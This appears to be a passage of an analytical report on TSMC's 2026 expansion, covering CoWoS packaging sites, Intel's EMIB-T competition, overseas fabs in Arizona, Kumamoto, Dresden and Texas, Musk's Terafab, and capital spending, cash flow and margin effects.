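Industry sources told 聯合新聞網 that volume production of CoPoS could start in Chiayi in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, while Tom's Hardware places it in the 2030s. The earlier dates fit Wei's remarks better, though the first production lines may be small. TSMC plans to start making 14-reticle packages with CoWoS in 2028, so the first ones will probably still be made on round wafers.

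### Packaging sites in Taiwan

Tom's Hardware counts 11 advanced packaging facilities in Taiwan. TSMC numbers its sites AP1 to AP8, with no AP4 in the list, and some sites have several buildings.

| Site | Location | Status and use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP1 | Hsinchu | Operating |
| AP2 | Tainan | Operating, three buildings |
| AP3 | Longtan | Operating |
| AP5 | Taichung | Operating and expanding |
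| AP6 | Zhunan | Operating and expanding, three buildings; SoIC |
| AP7 | Chiayi | First plants starting up, more planned; SoIC and packaging for Apple |
| AP8 | Tainan | Expanding; more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month expected by late 2026 |

AP8 would supply nearly a third of the 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month that TSMC is aiming for at the end of 2026. TSMC bought the building, a former display factory, from the Taiwanese company Innolux. Converting an existing building saves construction time, and packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. Packaging can therefore catch up faster than wafer production.

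That advantage depends on ordering early. Chen reported on 10 July that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders and feared late deliveries. Tools ordered that day would not arrive before February 2027.

Chiayi is likely to become the largest packaging site, but reports disagree about its progress. All three of the following accounts concern a groundbreaking ceremony on 12 July for the second phase of the science park there:

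- Two TSMC plants in the first phase had begun mass production in June, and three more would follow in the second, according to Tsai and Wu (2026), in *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*.
- Taiwan News also reported three more plants, but wrote that TSMC was still installing equipment in the first two and would start mass production in 2027.
- One plant was in mass production and another was preparing for it, with two more to come, according to Qin and Yang, in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

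Qin and Yang's account best matches what TSMC told reporters on a tour of the site. 聯合新聞網 reported at the time that the second plant, which can package Apple's processors, would start production first, and that TSMC was still moving tools into the first plant, which is intended for SoIC. If so, Chiayi's first output will add little packaging capacity for AI accelerators. The second phase of the park should be complete in 2031, though work on TSMC's part began in June 2026.

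In January the Taipei Times relayed a report that TSMC would build four packaging plants in 2026, two in Chiayi and two in the Southern Taiwan Science Park. TSMC declined to comment. In May Tien listed only two packaging plants in Taiwan for 2026. Four seemed to be under construction there at the time, so the January report may have included plants that TSMC started in 2025. TSMC plans a fifth in Arizona.

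TSMC does not publish a separate budget for packaging, but the category that includes it would get between $6 billion and $13 billion under the July budget. When Goldman Sachs analyst Evelyn Yu asked for packaging's share, Wei said that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is. He said testers had also become scarce because some customers' products need more testing.

### Work for outside firms

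TSMC also sends some of the work to specialist packaging and testing companies. These companies were expanding in July, while CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026). DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor* reports that ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC were taking orders TSMC could not fill.

Neither report gives the share of the work that goes to outside packaging companies such as ASE, which can be both partners and competitors of TSMC. A package still uses TSMC's CoWoS capacity if TSMC makes the interposer and ASE mounts it on the substrate, but not if ASE does the whole job for a customer. TSMC's CoWoS wafer capacity therefore doesn't show how many accelerators the whole industry can package.

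### Intel's EMIB-T

Intel offers the main alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages. Its EMIB method connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under their edges, instead of using a large interposer. In the original version, power had to take a long route around each bridge, which limited the current. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridge, so it can supply enough power for HBM4, as Tom's Hardware explains.

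Small bridges waste less silicon than large interposers. Intel claims that bridges use about 90% of a wafer, compared with about 60% for large interposers. The interposer figure matches the illustration above, where nine interposers of 5.5 reticles each cover 60% of the wafer.

The bridges may also make the package much cheaper. Analysts at Bernstein put EMIB in the low hundreds of dollars per chip and CoWoS at $900 to $1,000 for an accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin. But a lower yield could cancel that saving. In May, Chang and Chao cited reports of yields of about 90% for EMIB-T. The number seems to come from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. 鉅亨網's *台積電霸權危險了？傳英特爾先進封裝良率已衝到90%* quotes him on EMIB in general, and the number may not apply to the largest packages.

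If EMIB-T cost $250 per package at a 90% yield and CoWoS cost $950 at a 98% yield, Intel would have to start with 111 sets of chips for every 100 good packages, and TSMC with 102. EMIB-T would then be cheaper only if the processors and memory in each package cost less than about $7,600. For an accelerator with more expensive chips, the cost of Intel's extra losses would exceed the savings on packaging.

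At a briefing on 4 December, Intel announced that it had started making the first 9-reticle EMIB-T packages for a customer, with volume production to follow in 2027. An Intel executive claimed that no other company had begun production at this size, 聯合新聞網 reported. TSMC's 9-reticle CoWoS is still in development.

But Intel's nine reticles are the combined area of the processor and memory chips, whereas TSMC counts the area of the interposer beneath them, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). The outer dimensions are easier to compare. Intel's package measures about 120 by 120 mm, the same as the substrate TSMC planned in 2024 for its 8-reticle version. Intel is ahead on timing, but its package is therefore not necessarily larger than the one TSMC is developing. Intel did not disclose the yield of these first packages.

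Google has reportedly chosen Intel's EMIB-T over TSMC's CoWoS-L for its next TPU, according to *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026). In November, Microsoft agreed to use EMIB for its own data-centre chips, but the agreement named no chip, volume or date. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* called Microsoft the first company to commit publicly. By December, Intel also listed Amazon's cloud business and Cisco as EMIB customers and planned to spend $2.7 billion on packaging capacity in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*.

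Wei welcomed the competition in July. He said EMIB-T would give customers more flexibility and take some of the load off TSMC, which earns most of its revenue from wafers. If Intel packages a processor that TSMC made, TSMC loses a packaging order but can sell a wafer that might otherwise have been delayed. Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether customers who went to Intel for packaging might later move their wafer orders there too. Wei replied that the two businesses are separate, since otherwise ASE would also compete in wafers.

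ASE is a weak comparison because, unlike Intel, it has no advanced fabs to offer those customers. Wei's welcome also makes most sense while packaging is the tighter limit, because once TSMC has enough CoWoS capacity, it loses a sale whenever a customer has a chip packaged at Intel.

In October Wei put more emphasis on competing, saying CoWoS remained customers' first choice and had a record of good yields, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). He conceded that a rival's offer was competitive under some cost conditions, 聯合新聞網 reported. Huang said demand for CoWoS was still strong, so interest in EMIB-T had not yet left TSMC with spare packaging capacity.

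## Factories in the United States, Japan and Germany

About a third of the plants TSMC had under construction in May 2026 were outside Taiwan, most of them in Phoenix, Arizona, and the others in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany. TSMC is considering another site in Texas. Of the plants abroad, only the American ones and the second fab in Japan are meant for processes that AI accelerators use.

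Lee listed the overseas sites on the day of the symposium. The table compares that list with the position in early December.

| Site | Process | Status in May 2026 | Latest status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | In production | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Tools due in second half of 2026 | Tool installation under way | Third quarter of 2027 |
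| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | Tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | – | Work due to begin in 2026 | Site preparation begun by July | – |
| Arizona, fifth fab | – | Planned | Groundbreaking on 4 December | – |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Work due to begin in 2026 | Early construction | – |
| Kumamoto, first fab | 28 and 22 nm | In production | In production, adding capacity | Already running |
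| Kumamoto, second fab | N3 | Upgraded to 3 nm | On track | 2028 |
| Dresden | 28 and 22 nm, then 16 and 12 nm | Under construction, on schedule | Under construction | – |
| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nm or newer | – | Proposal only | 2031 |

### Arizona

The first Phoenix fab makes chips on N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process. These chips include Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普兩度喊台積電投資3,650億美元 公司澄清：未加碼*. Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple devices in 2026, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports.

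Apple's figure of 100 million chips a year gives a rough idea of the fab's size. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, so Apple would need 156,000 wafers a year, or 13,000 a month. Smaller chips for watches would lower the number of wafers, and faulty chips would raise it. Apple's orders would use just under 1% of TSMC's total capacity. Even with other customers' orders included, the 1.8-fold rise in Arizona's output in 2026 is from a small base.

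TSMC told the symposium that yields in Arizona were comparable to those in Taiwan. It had spent years removing faults from its 5-nanometre family of processes in Taiwan before it copied one of them, N4, to Phoenix. The 3-nanometre process will have had almost five years of the same work by the time the second Arizona fab starts, so similar yields are plausible there too.

TSMC had planned to open the second fab in 2028. In January it moved the start up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. In October Wei said the fab would start in the third quarter of 2027, which he called slightly earlier than planned, according to 张. The January change was larger, since the third quarter was already within the period TSMC had announced.

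By October TSMC was installing tools in the second fab, which leaves nine to twelve months before volume production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives September 2027 as the date for the first tools in the third fab. The same interval would put that fab's first 2-nanometre wafers in mid-2028, though a process new to Phoenix could take longer, and TSMC promises them only by the end of the decade. According to *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, Wei said in October 2025 that he wanted to bring 2-nanometre production to Arizona faster, so a date before 2030 would fit his plan.

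The fifth fab is part of a new South Campus. In January, TSMC bought about 902 acres for expansion, described in the May presentation as the "second large parcel". Its original site covers about 1,078 acres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The two campuses should eventually make chips on every process from N4 to A14, though TSMC has given no year for A14 in Phoenix.

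Staffing could slow the later fabs. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and expects the finished site to need more than 18,000. It has to recruit and train about four times its current workforce there and find experienced engineers for each new process.

### Why Arizona's chips still depend on Taiwan

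Blackwell processors made in Phoenix still need CoWoS packaging, and TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. Unless an outside company packages the chips, they have to be shipped there.

The Phoenix fabs' dependence on Taiwan for packaging matters more than the cost of freight, which is minor because a wafer weighs only about 130 grams. If an earthquake or a blockade closed the packaging plants in Taiwan, the Phoenix fabs could keep making processors, but TSMC couldn't turn them into working accelerators. Arizona's wafers also need the same CoWoS capacity as Taiwan's, so a new fab in Phoenix doesn't relieve the packaging shortage.

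In January, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant. It began early construction work during 2026, but did not say in its December announcement which chips the plant would package or when. If the plant takes two years to build, it will open in 2028 at the earliest, after the second fab. The first 3-nanometre AI chips from Phoenix will therefore probably have to be packaged elsewhere.

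### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown more than twentyfold since 2020.

| Announced | Total investment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| By 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 12 fabs and packaging plants, and a research centre |

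Wei announced the last $100 billion on the July earnings call. He said it would pay for several more wafer fabs at 2 nanometres and below, as well as packaging plants. When Sunny Lin of UBS asked about the schedule, he said there would probably be "four or more" additional plants, and confirmed that this number included both wafer production and packaging.

IBTimes UK and TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) both give an eventual total of ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. The total of 12 is better supported than the split, which would be right only if all four new plants were wafer fabs, and that contradicts Wei's answer.

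The $100 billion is also tight for four wafer fabs. TechSpot estimates that a leading-edge 2-nanometre fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, so the money would cover three or four. It would go further if one or two of the plants were for packaging, which needs less expensive equipment.

TSMC has set no deadline for spending the money. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked on the July call whether it would take three years or five. Wei replied that the company was trying to speed up its plan, but that the schedule depended on the market and customers' demand. At the 2026 rate, $265 billion is more than four years of TSMC's capital spending worldwide. The company could slow the later plants if AI demand weakened, without formally cutting its commitment.

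At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Donald Trump, standing with him, said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still repeated the higher figure, as Reuters' *TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona* reported. TSMC's figure is more reliable because the company is making the investment and the July transcript supports it.

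### Customers, subsidies and tariffs

TSMC attributes the expansion mainly to demand from American customers. Wei said in October that the largest of them were asking for more production in the United States. GeekRadar reports that AMD has tested fifth-generation EPYC server processors made at the Phoenix fab and plans to make the sixth generation there at 2 nanometres. Customers with two sources for the same chip are less exposed to a disaster or conflict in Taiwan.

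Plants abroad cost more to run and lower TSMC's profit margin, so public money also matters. In November 2024 the Biden administration finalised up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for the first three fabs. The grants came to about 10% of the investment then planned, $65 billion, but are 2.5% of the investment planned now.

A federal tax credit could be worth much more. It returns 35% of a fab's qualifying cost if construction begins before the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The credit on a $25 billion fab could reach $8.75 billion, more than the entire 2024 grant. The deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab in December, even though it had only reached site preparation on the fourth by July.

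In 2020, TSMC announced its original decision to build in Arizona, years before the tariffs of Trump's second term. Those tariffs therefore can't explain that decision, although Trump credited them for it. They more plausibly influenced the two $100 billion increases, both of which came during that term. The first increase was part of a March 2025 agreement with Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* (Stein, 2026) also links the present commitment to a US-Taiwan trade and investment agreement. Customers also wanted American capacity at the time, so it is hard to tell how much TSMC would have built without the pressure.

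The US government is concerned that so much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Trump has pressed Taiwan to reduce this concentration and accused it of "stealing" American chip business, an accusation the Taiwanese government disputes, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC's plans will reduce the concentration only slowly, since more than two-thirds of the plants Wei counted in October are in Taiwan.

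### Taiwan's hold on the newest processes

Many people in Taiwan have the opposite worry, that the island could lose its most valuable industry. Wei seemed to be responding to them in July when, immediately after announcing the extra $100 billion for Arizona, he told analysts that TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and would keep investing there.

Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has also debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs may be. The effect would depend on how far behind Taiwan those fabs had to stay, because TSMC already starts each new process in Taiwan and copies it abroad later. Phoenix will start 3-nanometre production almost five years after Tainan. For 2-nanometre chips, the gap will be roughly three to five years.

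A rule that kept overseas fabs one generation behind Taiwan's would change little. Taiwan will have been making N2 for almost two years when Phoenix starts N3 in 2027, and should be making A14 by the time Phoenix makes N2 in volume.

If a rule required TSMC's American fabs to stay two generations behind Taiwan, TSMC could not start N3 production in Phoenix until A14 was in production in Taiwan in 2028, and the second fab would stand idle for months. N2 production in Arizona would have to wait for the generation after A14. TSMC would have to either delay its American fabs or use them to make older products while its customers were asking for newer ones.

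### Japan's second fab moves to 3 nanometres

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, and the company is adding capacity there for image sensors. These products are used in cameras and cars, so the fab's 2.3-fold rise in output in 2026 does not increase the supply of AI processors.

TSMC originally intended its second Kumamoto fab for 7-nanometre-class chips, but Lee reports that it upgraded the plan to 3 nanometres because of strong demand. On the July call, Wei said that most older kinds of chip were not selling especially well, while demand for advanced ones far exceeded supply. A 3-nanometre fab will therefore be easier to fill than a 7-nanometre one, and each wafer will bring in more revenue.

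The change was possible because TSMC had not yet equipped the building. A fab's shell and clean room can serve several processes, within limits, but its tools largely determine what it can make. The 3-nanometre process needs EUV lithography, which TSMC's original 7-nanometre process did not use, so the new plan requires more expensive equipment.

Wei said in October that the Kumamoto project was going well and would reach volume production in 2028. That is about a year after the other two 3-nanometre fabs he listed in April, in Tainan and Phoenix. The only packaging plant among TSMC's current overseas projects is in Arizona, so AI chips from Kumamoto will also have to be shipped elsewhere for packaging, though Taiwan is much closer to Japan than to Phoenix.

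### Germany's fab for cars and industry

The Dresden fab belongs to ESMC, TSMC's European venture. Wei says it will make automotive and industrial chips. It will start with 28- and 22-nanometre processes and add 16- and 12-nanometre ones later. A nearby supplier of proven chips is more useful to carmakers than the smallest transistors, which brake and engine controllers don't need.

AI accelerators need an advanced manufacturing process. Nvidia used a 12-nanometre process for its leading data-centre chip in 2017 and has moved to much denser ones since. Converting the Dresden factory, as TSMC plans to do in Kumamoto, would change the purpose of the project.

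The Dresden fab will not add much to the supply of supporting chips for AI data centres either. Wei said in July that power-management chips were in short supply because the data centres need so many of them. But he gave 90 and 180 nanometres as examples of the processes used to make them, and both are much older than any process planned for Dresden.

### The proposal for Texas

On 15 October Wei confirmed that TSMC was looking beyond Arizona and had sent teams to Texas. On 23 November a TSMC subsidiary applied to the state for a limit on school property taxes for a $22.6 billion project on more than 3,200 acres in Brazos County. The project would make chips at 2 nanometres or below for AI, other high-performance computing and phones, according to CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property tax limit*.

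According to Tom's Hardware's account of the filing, construction in Texas would begin in 2027, most of the spending on tools would come in 2030, and production would start in 2031. A14 should by then have been in volume production for about three years, so a fab there that opened with 2-nanometre chips would be at least a generation behind.

The filing does not give a wafer capacity, but the budget suggests a modest first step. Tom's Hardware estimates that 2-nanometre capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that rate, the $22.6 billion budget would buy capacity of 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month. The land is about 1.6 times the size of the two Phoenix campuses together, which leaves ample room to expand. 聯合新聞網 reports that a Texas site could eventually match Arizona, with several fabs.

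TSMC told the state that the tax limit would decide whether it built there, and that it was still considering Arizona. The limit would save TSMC about $354 million, only 1.6% of the investment. Companies applying for a tax break have an incentive to call it decisive, and the state comptroller's office has not audited TSMC's projections. The federal credit could be worth more than 20 times as much if most of the project qualified, but TSMC would technically have to begin construction before the end of 2026 to claim it.

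The comptroller has recommended the application, and the local school district will hold a public hearing on 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). The district and the governor still have to approve the application. The filing does not oblige TSMC to buy the land or build on it.

### Terafab and who would run it

Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex, is in neighbouring Grimes County. His companies Tesla and SpaceX intend to make chips there for robots, self-driving taxis and data centres in orbit. Work on the $16.8 billion first phase began in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

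TSMC has discussed using part of the complex, but the two sides have described the arrangement differently. On 3 October Musk called the talks "just discussions, but something may come of it". Four days later he said his own companies would build and operate Terafab, and TSMC might sublease part of it but have no larger role. On 15 October Wei said various arrangements were possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*). On 20 October Musk repeated that Terafab would operate independently.

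These positions would allow a deal in which TSMC rented a building, installed its own tools and ran that section, while Musk's companies ran the rest. TSMC would gain space without building all of it, though it would still need equipment and trained staff. It probably also wants control to protect its manufacturing methods, since Intel is a partner in Terafab and competes with TSMC for customers.

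In November, Nikkei reported that Terafab was renegotiating terms with TSMC. The talks covered operational control and how much each side would invest, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk, Samsung kadar bellek üretmek için kolları sıvadı*. Musk had earlier opposed letting TSMC take a stake in the complex or own and operate it outright.

Terafab's targets help to explain why it might want an experienced partner. It has told equipment suppliers that it aims for a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. At the cost Tom's Hardware gives for 2-nanometre capacity, the processor lines alone would cost $375 billion to $525 billion. Origo reports that planning documents put the whole project at $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with later expansions. Even the higher sum would pay for capacity of fewer than 100,000 processor wafers a month, with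 nothing left for memory.

The schedule is just as ambitious. Observer reported that Musk hopes for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledged considerable uncertainty. A company that has never run a fab would then reach volume production less than three years after starting construction. TSMC, with almost four decades of experience, took more than four years from announcing its first Arizona fab to producing chips there in volume.

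## July to December 2026: higher spending and how it is paid for

On 16 July, the day Wei added $100 billion to the Arizona plan, Huang raised TSMC's capital budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion. The midpoint of $62 billion is 52% more than the company spent in 2025 and $6 billion more than it planned in April. Qasim and Tyagi (2026), in *TSMC postQ*, report that analysts had expected $53.6 billion, less than TSMC's April figure, and that the shares fell after the announcement.

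### What the extra money is for

When Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked what had changed since January, Wei said that demand kept rising, with customers pressing for more capacity, and that tools were getting more expensive. He did not say how much of the increase came from demand and how much from prices. A 5% price rise across the whole $56 billion, for example, would account for $2.8 billion, nearly half of the increase, without adding any capacity. Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* (2026) attributed the increase to the big cloud companies, which had raised their own budgets for 2027.

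TSMC divided the larger budget in the same proportions as in January: 70% to 80% ($42 billion to $51 billion) for advanced processes, about 10% for specialty ones and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. These ranges are too wide to show whether packaging, which was delaying customers at the time, received a larger share relative to wafer production.

In October Huang confirmed the budget, even though TSMC had raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40% to about 44%.

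### A large fourth quarter

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. The total of $40.6 billion is almost as much as it spent in all of 2025, but it leaves $19 billion to $23 billion for the last three months. Even the lower figure would be 23% more than TSMC spent in the second quarter, the highest of the three quarters.

If the company matched its second-quarter pace, it would spend about $56 billion for the year, its April target. Meeting the higher July target therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth quarter. Late deliveries could push some of the spending into 2027. Huang conceded in October that equipment was in short supply but said TSMC had worked with its suppliers well in advance, 张 reported. TSMC missed its range in 2023, but analysts still expected it to reach its range this time, with an average estimate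 of $61.3 billion for 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電明年資本支出上看900億美元！估3奈米產能利用率衝破120%* (2026).

### Why the board approved $146.6 billion

TSMC's board approves capital spending at its quarterly meetings, and in 2026 it approved far more than the year's budget. The table's first three amounts for 2026 come from the board resolutions TSMC (2026) published in February, May and August. The November amount comes from The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), and *TSMC's board approves USD45 billion spending package on new fabs* lists the approvals for 2025.

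| Board approvals ($ billion) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 17.1 | 45.0 |
| Second quarter | 15.2 | 31.3 |
| Third quarter | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Fourth quarter | 15.0 | 40.9 |
| Total approved | 68.0 | 146.6 |
| Spent or budgeted for the year | 40.9 | 60–64 |

The 2026 approvals add up to $146,615.5 million, matching the total in EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes explains that an approval covers several years and is not a spending target for the year. TSMC uses the money as construction advances and tools arrive. Approvals also exceeded spending in 2025, though by less.

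The board's November package includes $19.4 billion for advanced-process tools, $10.8 billion for property and leases, and $6.1 billion for equipment in TSMC's 2027 research and recurring budgets.

The board approved $214.6 billion over 2025 and 2026. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, its spending over the two years will be about $103 billion, leaving about $112 billion approved but unspent, or nearly two years of spending at the 2026 rate. This estimate is rough because some of the 2025 spending must have drawn on older approvals, so the remainder could be larger, and leased assets may never appear as capital expenditure. TSMC can also delay projects after the board approves them.

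In May the board also agreed to invest up to $20 billion in TSMC Arizona. That is a transfer from the parent company to its subsidiary, so adding it to the $146.6 billion would probably count spending on some factories twice.

### Cash from customers

TSMC pays for its factories mostly with the money its customers pay for chips.

| 2026 (NT$ billion) | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Dividends paid |
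|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 699 | 351 | 130 |
| Second quarter | 783 | 496 | 156 |
| Third quarter | 920 | 443 | 156 |
| Nine months | 2,402 | 1,290 | 442 |

TSMC used 54% of its cash from operations for capital spending and 18% for dividends, which left about NT$670 billion ($21 billion). Its cash and securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September. In the second quarter of 2023, by contrast, its capital spending exceeded its cash from operations.

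Borrowing pays for a small part of the spending. In February the board approved up to NT$60 billion (about $1.9 billion) of new bonds, which would cover 3% of the 2026 budget.

Cash will be tighter in the fourth quarter. At the top of the range, TSMC would spend about NT$740 billion and pay about NT$180 billion in dividends, together as much cash as its operations produced in the third quarter. But it expects revenue to rise by 14%, so it should still not need to draw on its savings.

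After the July announcement, analysts lowered their forecasts of free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, according to Qasim and Tyagi. The board seems unworried, as it raised the quarterly dividend from NT$7 to NT$9 a share in November, according to 聯合新聞網's *驚喜！台積電董事會拍板五議案、季配息拉升至9元 認購OpenAI特別股* (2026). With about 26 billion shares, the new dividend costs more than US$7 billion a quarter.

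At the same meeting, the board approved investments of up to $500 million each in the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research had asked whether TSMC might invest in its customers' customers, as some of its customers were doing. Wei answered "so far, no", so the approval changed TSMC's policy within four months. Together, the two stakes come to less than 2% of the 2026 capital budget, too little to finance much demand for TSMC's chips.

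### Does revenue outgrow spending?

In April, Huang told Sunny Lin of UBS that revenue should grow faster than spending, repeating his view from October 2025. He said he expected no "sudden surge in capital intensity" (spending as a share of revenue) in the next several years.

The first part of that answer, that spending grows more slowly than revenue, does not hold for 2026. Revenue growth of 44% would raise the 2025 total of $122.4 billion to about $176 billion. Spending would have to stay below $59 billion to grow more slowly than that, and TSMC's budget starts at $60 billion. The claim didn't fit the April figures either, since a budget of $56 billion meant spending growth of 37% when TSMC was forecasting revenue growth of "above 30%".

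| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 75.9 | 122.4 | 176 |
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 36.3 | 40.9 | 60–64 |
| Spending as a share of revenue | 48% | 33% | 34–36% |

The second part of Huang's claim holds up better. Spending as a share of revenue rises by only one to three percentage points in 2026. Over the four years from 2022, revenue grows 132% and spending about 71%, so the claim is true of that period. But 2022 was near the peak of the previous building programme. Measured from 2024, when spending was low, revenue grows 96% and spending 108%.

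Whether he is right about later years depends on how fast sales grow. TSMC's January forecast of nearly 25% annual growth would have put revenue at $176 billion in 2027, so the company is a year ahead of that forecast. If revenue merely matched the forecast in 2029, it would grow by about 16% a year until then, and spending would have to grow more slowly still. Wei has said that AI demand is stronger than TSMC forecast in January, so revenue may well grow faster than that.

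### What new factories take from profit

Depreciation spreads the cost of a tool over several years. A $100 million tool might add $20 million a year to expenses for five years, however few wafers it processes. A new 2-nanometre line therefore incurs full depreciation while it still produces few good wafers, which lowers the whole company's gross margin.

In July TSMC estimated this gross margin dilution at 3 to 4 percentage points for the second half of 2026. In January and April it had estimated 2 to 3 points for the full year. The second half should bring in about 57% of the year's revenue, so if there was little dilution in the first half, the July estimate amounts to roughly 2 points over the full year, which is at the low end of the earlier estimate.

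Dilution was probably small in the first half, because 2-nanometre sales started slowly. Qasim and Tyagi report that second-quarter revenue from the node was about 51% below analysts' expectations.

Overseas plants also lower gross margin. In October Huang estimated the reduction at close to 2 percentage points for 2026 and said it would widen to 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs start up. The reduction from the 2-nanometre process should fade as output rises, but the overseas one may last longer because running costs abroad are higher.

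TSMC's gross margin is high enough to absorb both effects. It was 67.7% in the second quarter and 66.4% in the third, and the company forecast 65% to 67% for the fourth. Without the two effects, the fourth-quarter margin would be around 71% or 72%. If overseas dilution doubled from 2 percentage points to 4 and nothing else changed, a margin of 66% would fall to 64%, well above the company's long-term target of 56% or more.

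The 2-nanometre ramp reduces gross profit by $3 billion to $4 billion on second-half revenue of about $100 billion. A reduction in gross margin of 3 to 4 percentage points from overseas factories would cost another $5 billion to $7 billion a year at 2026 revenue. The upper estimate is more than half of what TSMC spent on factories in the first quarter.

Full factories are the main reason the margin has held up. Qasim and Tyagi put capacity utilization at 96.6% in the second quarter, so TSMC spread its depreciation over almost as many wafers as it could make. In January, TSMC also expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, far less than revenue. Bank of America expects depreciation to grow by about 20% a year to 2028 and the gross margin to stay close to 70%, according to 聯合新聞網's *目標價維持3,100元 美銀：台積電2027年資本支出上看850億美元* (2026).

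The same analysts estimate that the Arizona business, excluding subsidies, had a net profit margin of 38% in the second quarter, compared with minus 90% in 2025 and a company average of about 50%. A young fab's results can evidently improve quickly as it uses more of its capacity. But Arizona brought in only about 4% of TSMC's revenue, and the second and third fabs will each have the same costly start.

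TSMC also keeps introducing new nodes, which dilute its margin at first. It expected 3-nanometre chips to reach the company's average margin in the second half of 2026, almost four years after volume production began. If 2-nanometre chips take as long, they will reach it around 2029, a year after A14 starts to dilute the margin.

Morningstar expects TSMC to raise prices in 2027, which could cover some of these costs. Wei told analysts in July that he was "jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase. He wanted a margin high enough to sustain TSMC's expansion.

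### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

TSMC has refused all year to give a spending figure beyond 2026. In October it said it was too early to do so, and Huang repeated only that the total for 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. This is a weak commitment, because after spending $62 billion in 2026, the company would need only $39 billion more over the following two years to reach $101 billion. Wei went a little further in July, telling analysts they could bet that the budget would continue to increase.

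Analysts have filled the gap with their own forecasts. JPMorgan's figures are from 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*.

| Forecast of capital spending ($ billion) | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of analysts, October | 75 | – |
| Bank of America, August | 78 | – |
| Goldman Sachs, October | 85 | – |
| UBS, October | 90 | – |
| JPMorgan, November | 90 | 109 |

These forecasts imply that spending will grow by 21% to 45% in 2027. To keep spending at the same share of revenue as in 2026, TSMC would need revenue of about $213 billion to $256 billion. Bank of America also said spending could reach $80 billion to $85 billion if TSMC kept turning board approvals into spending at a similar rate. That was before the board approved another $40.9 billion in November, so the higher forecasts now look more plausible than they did in August.

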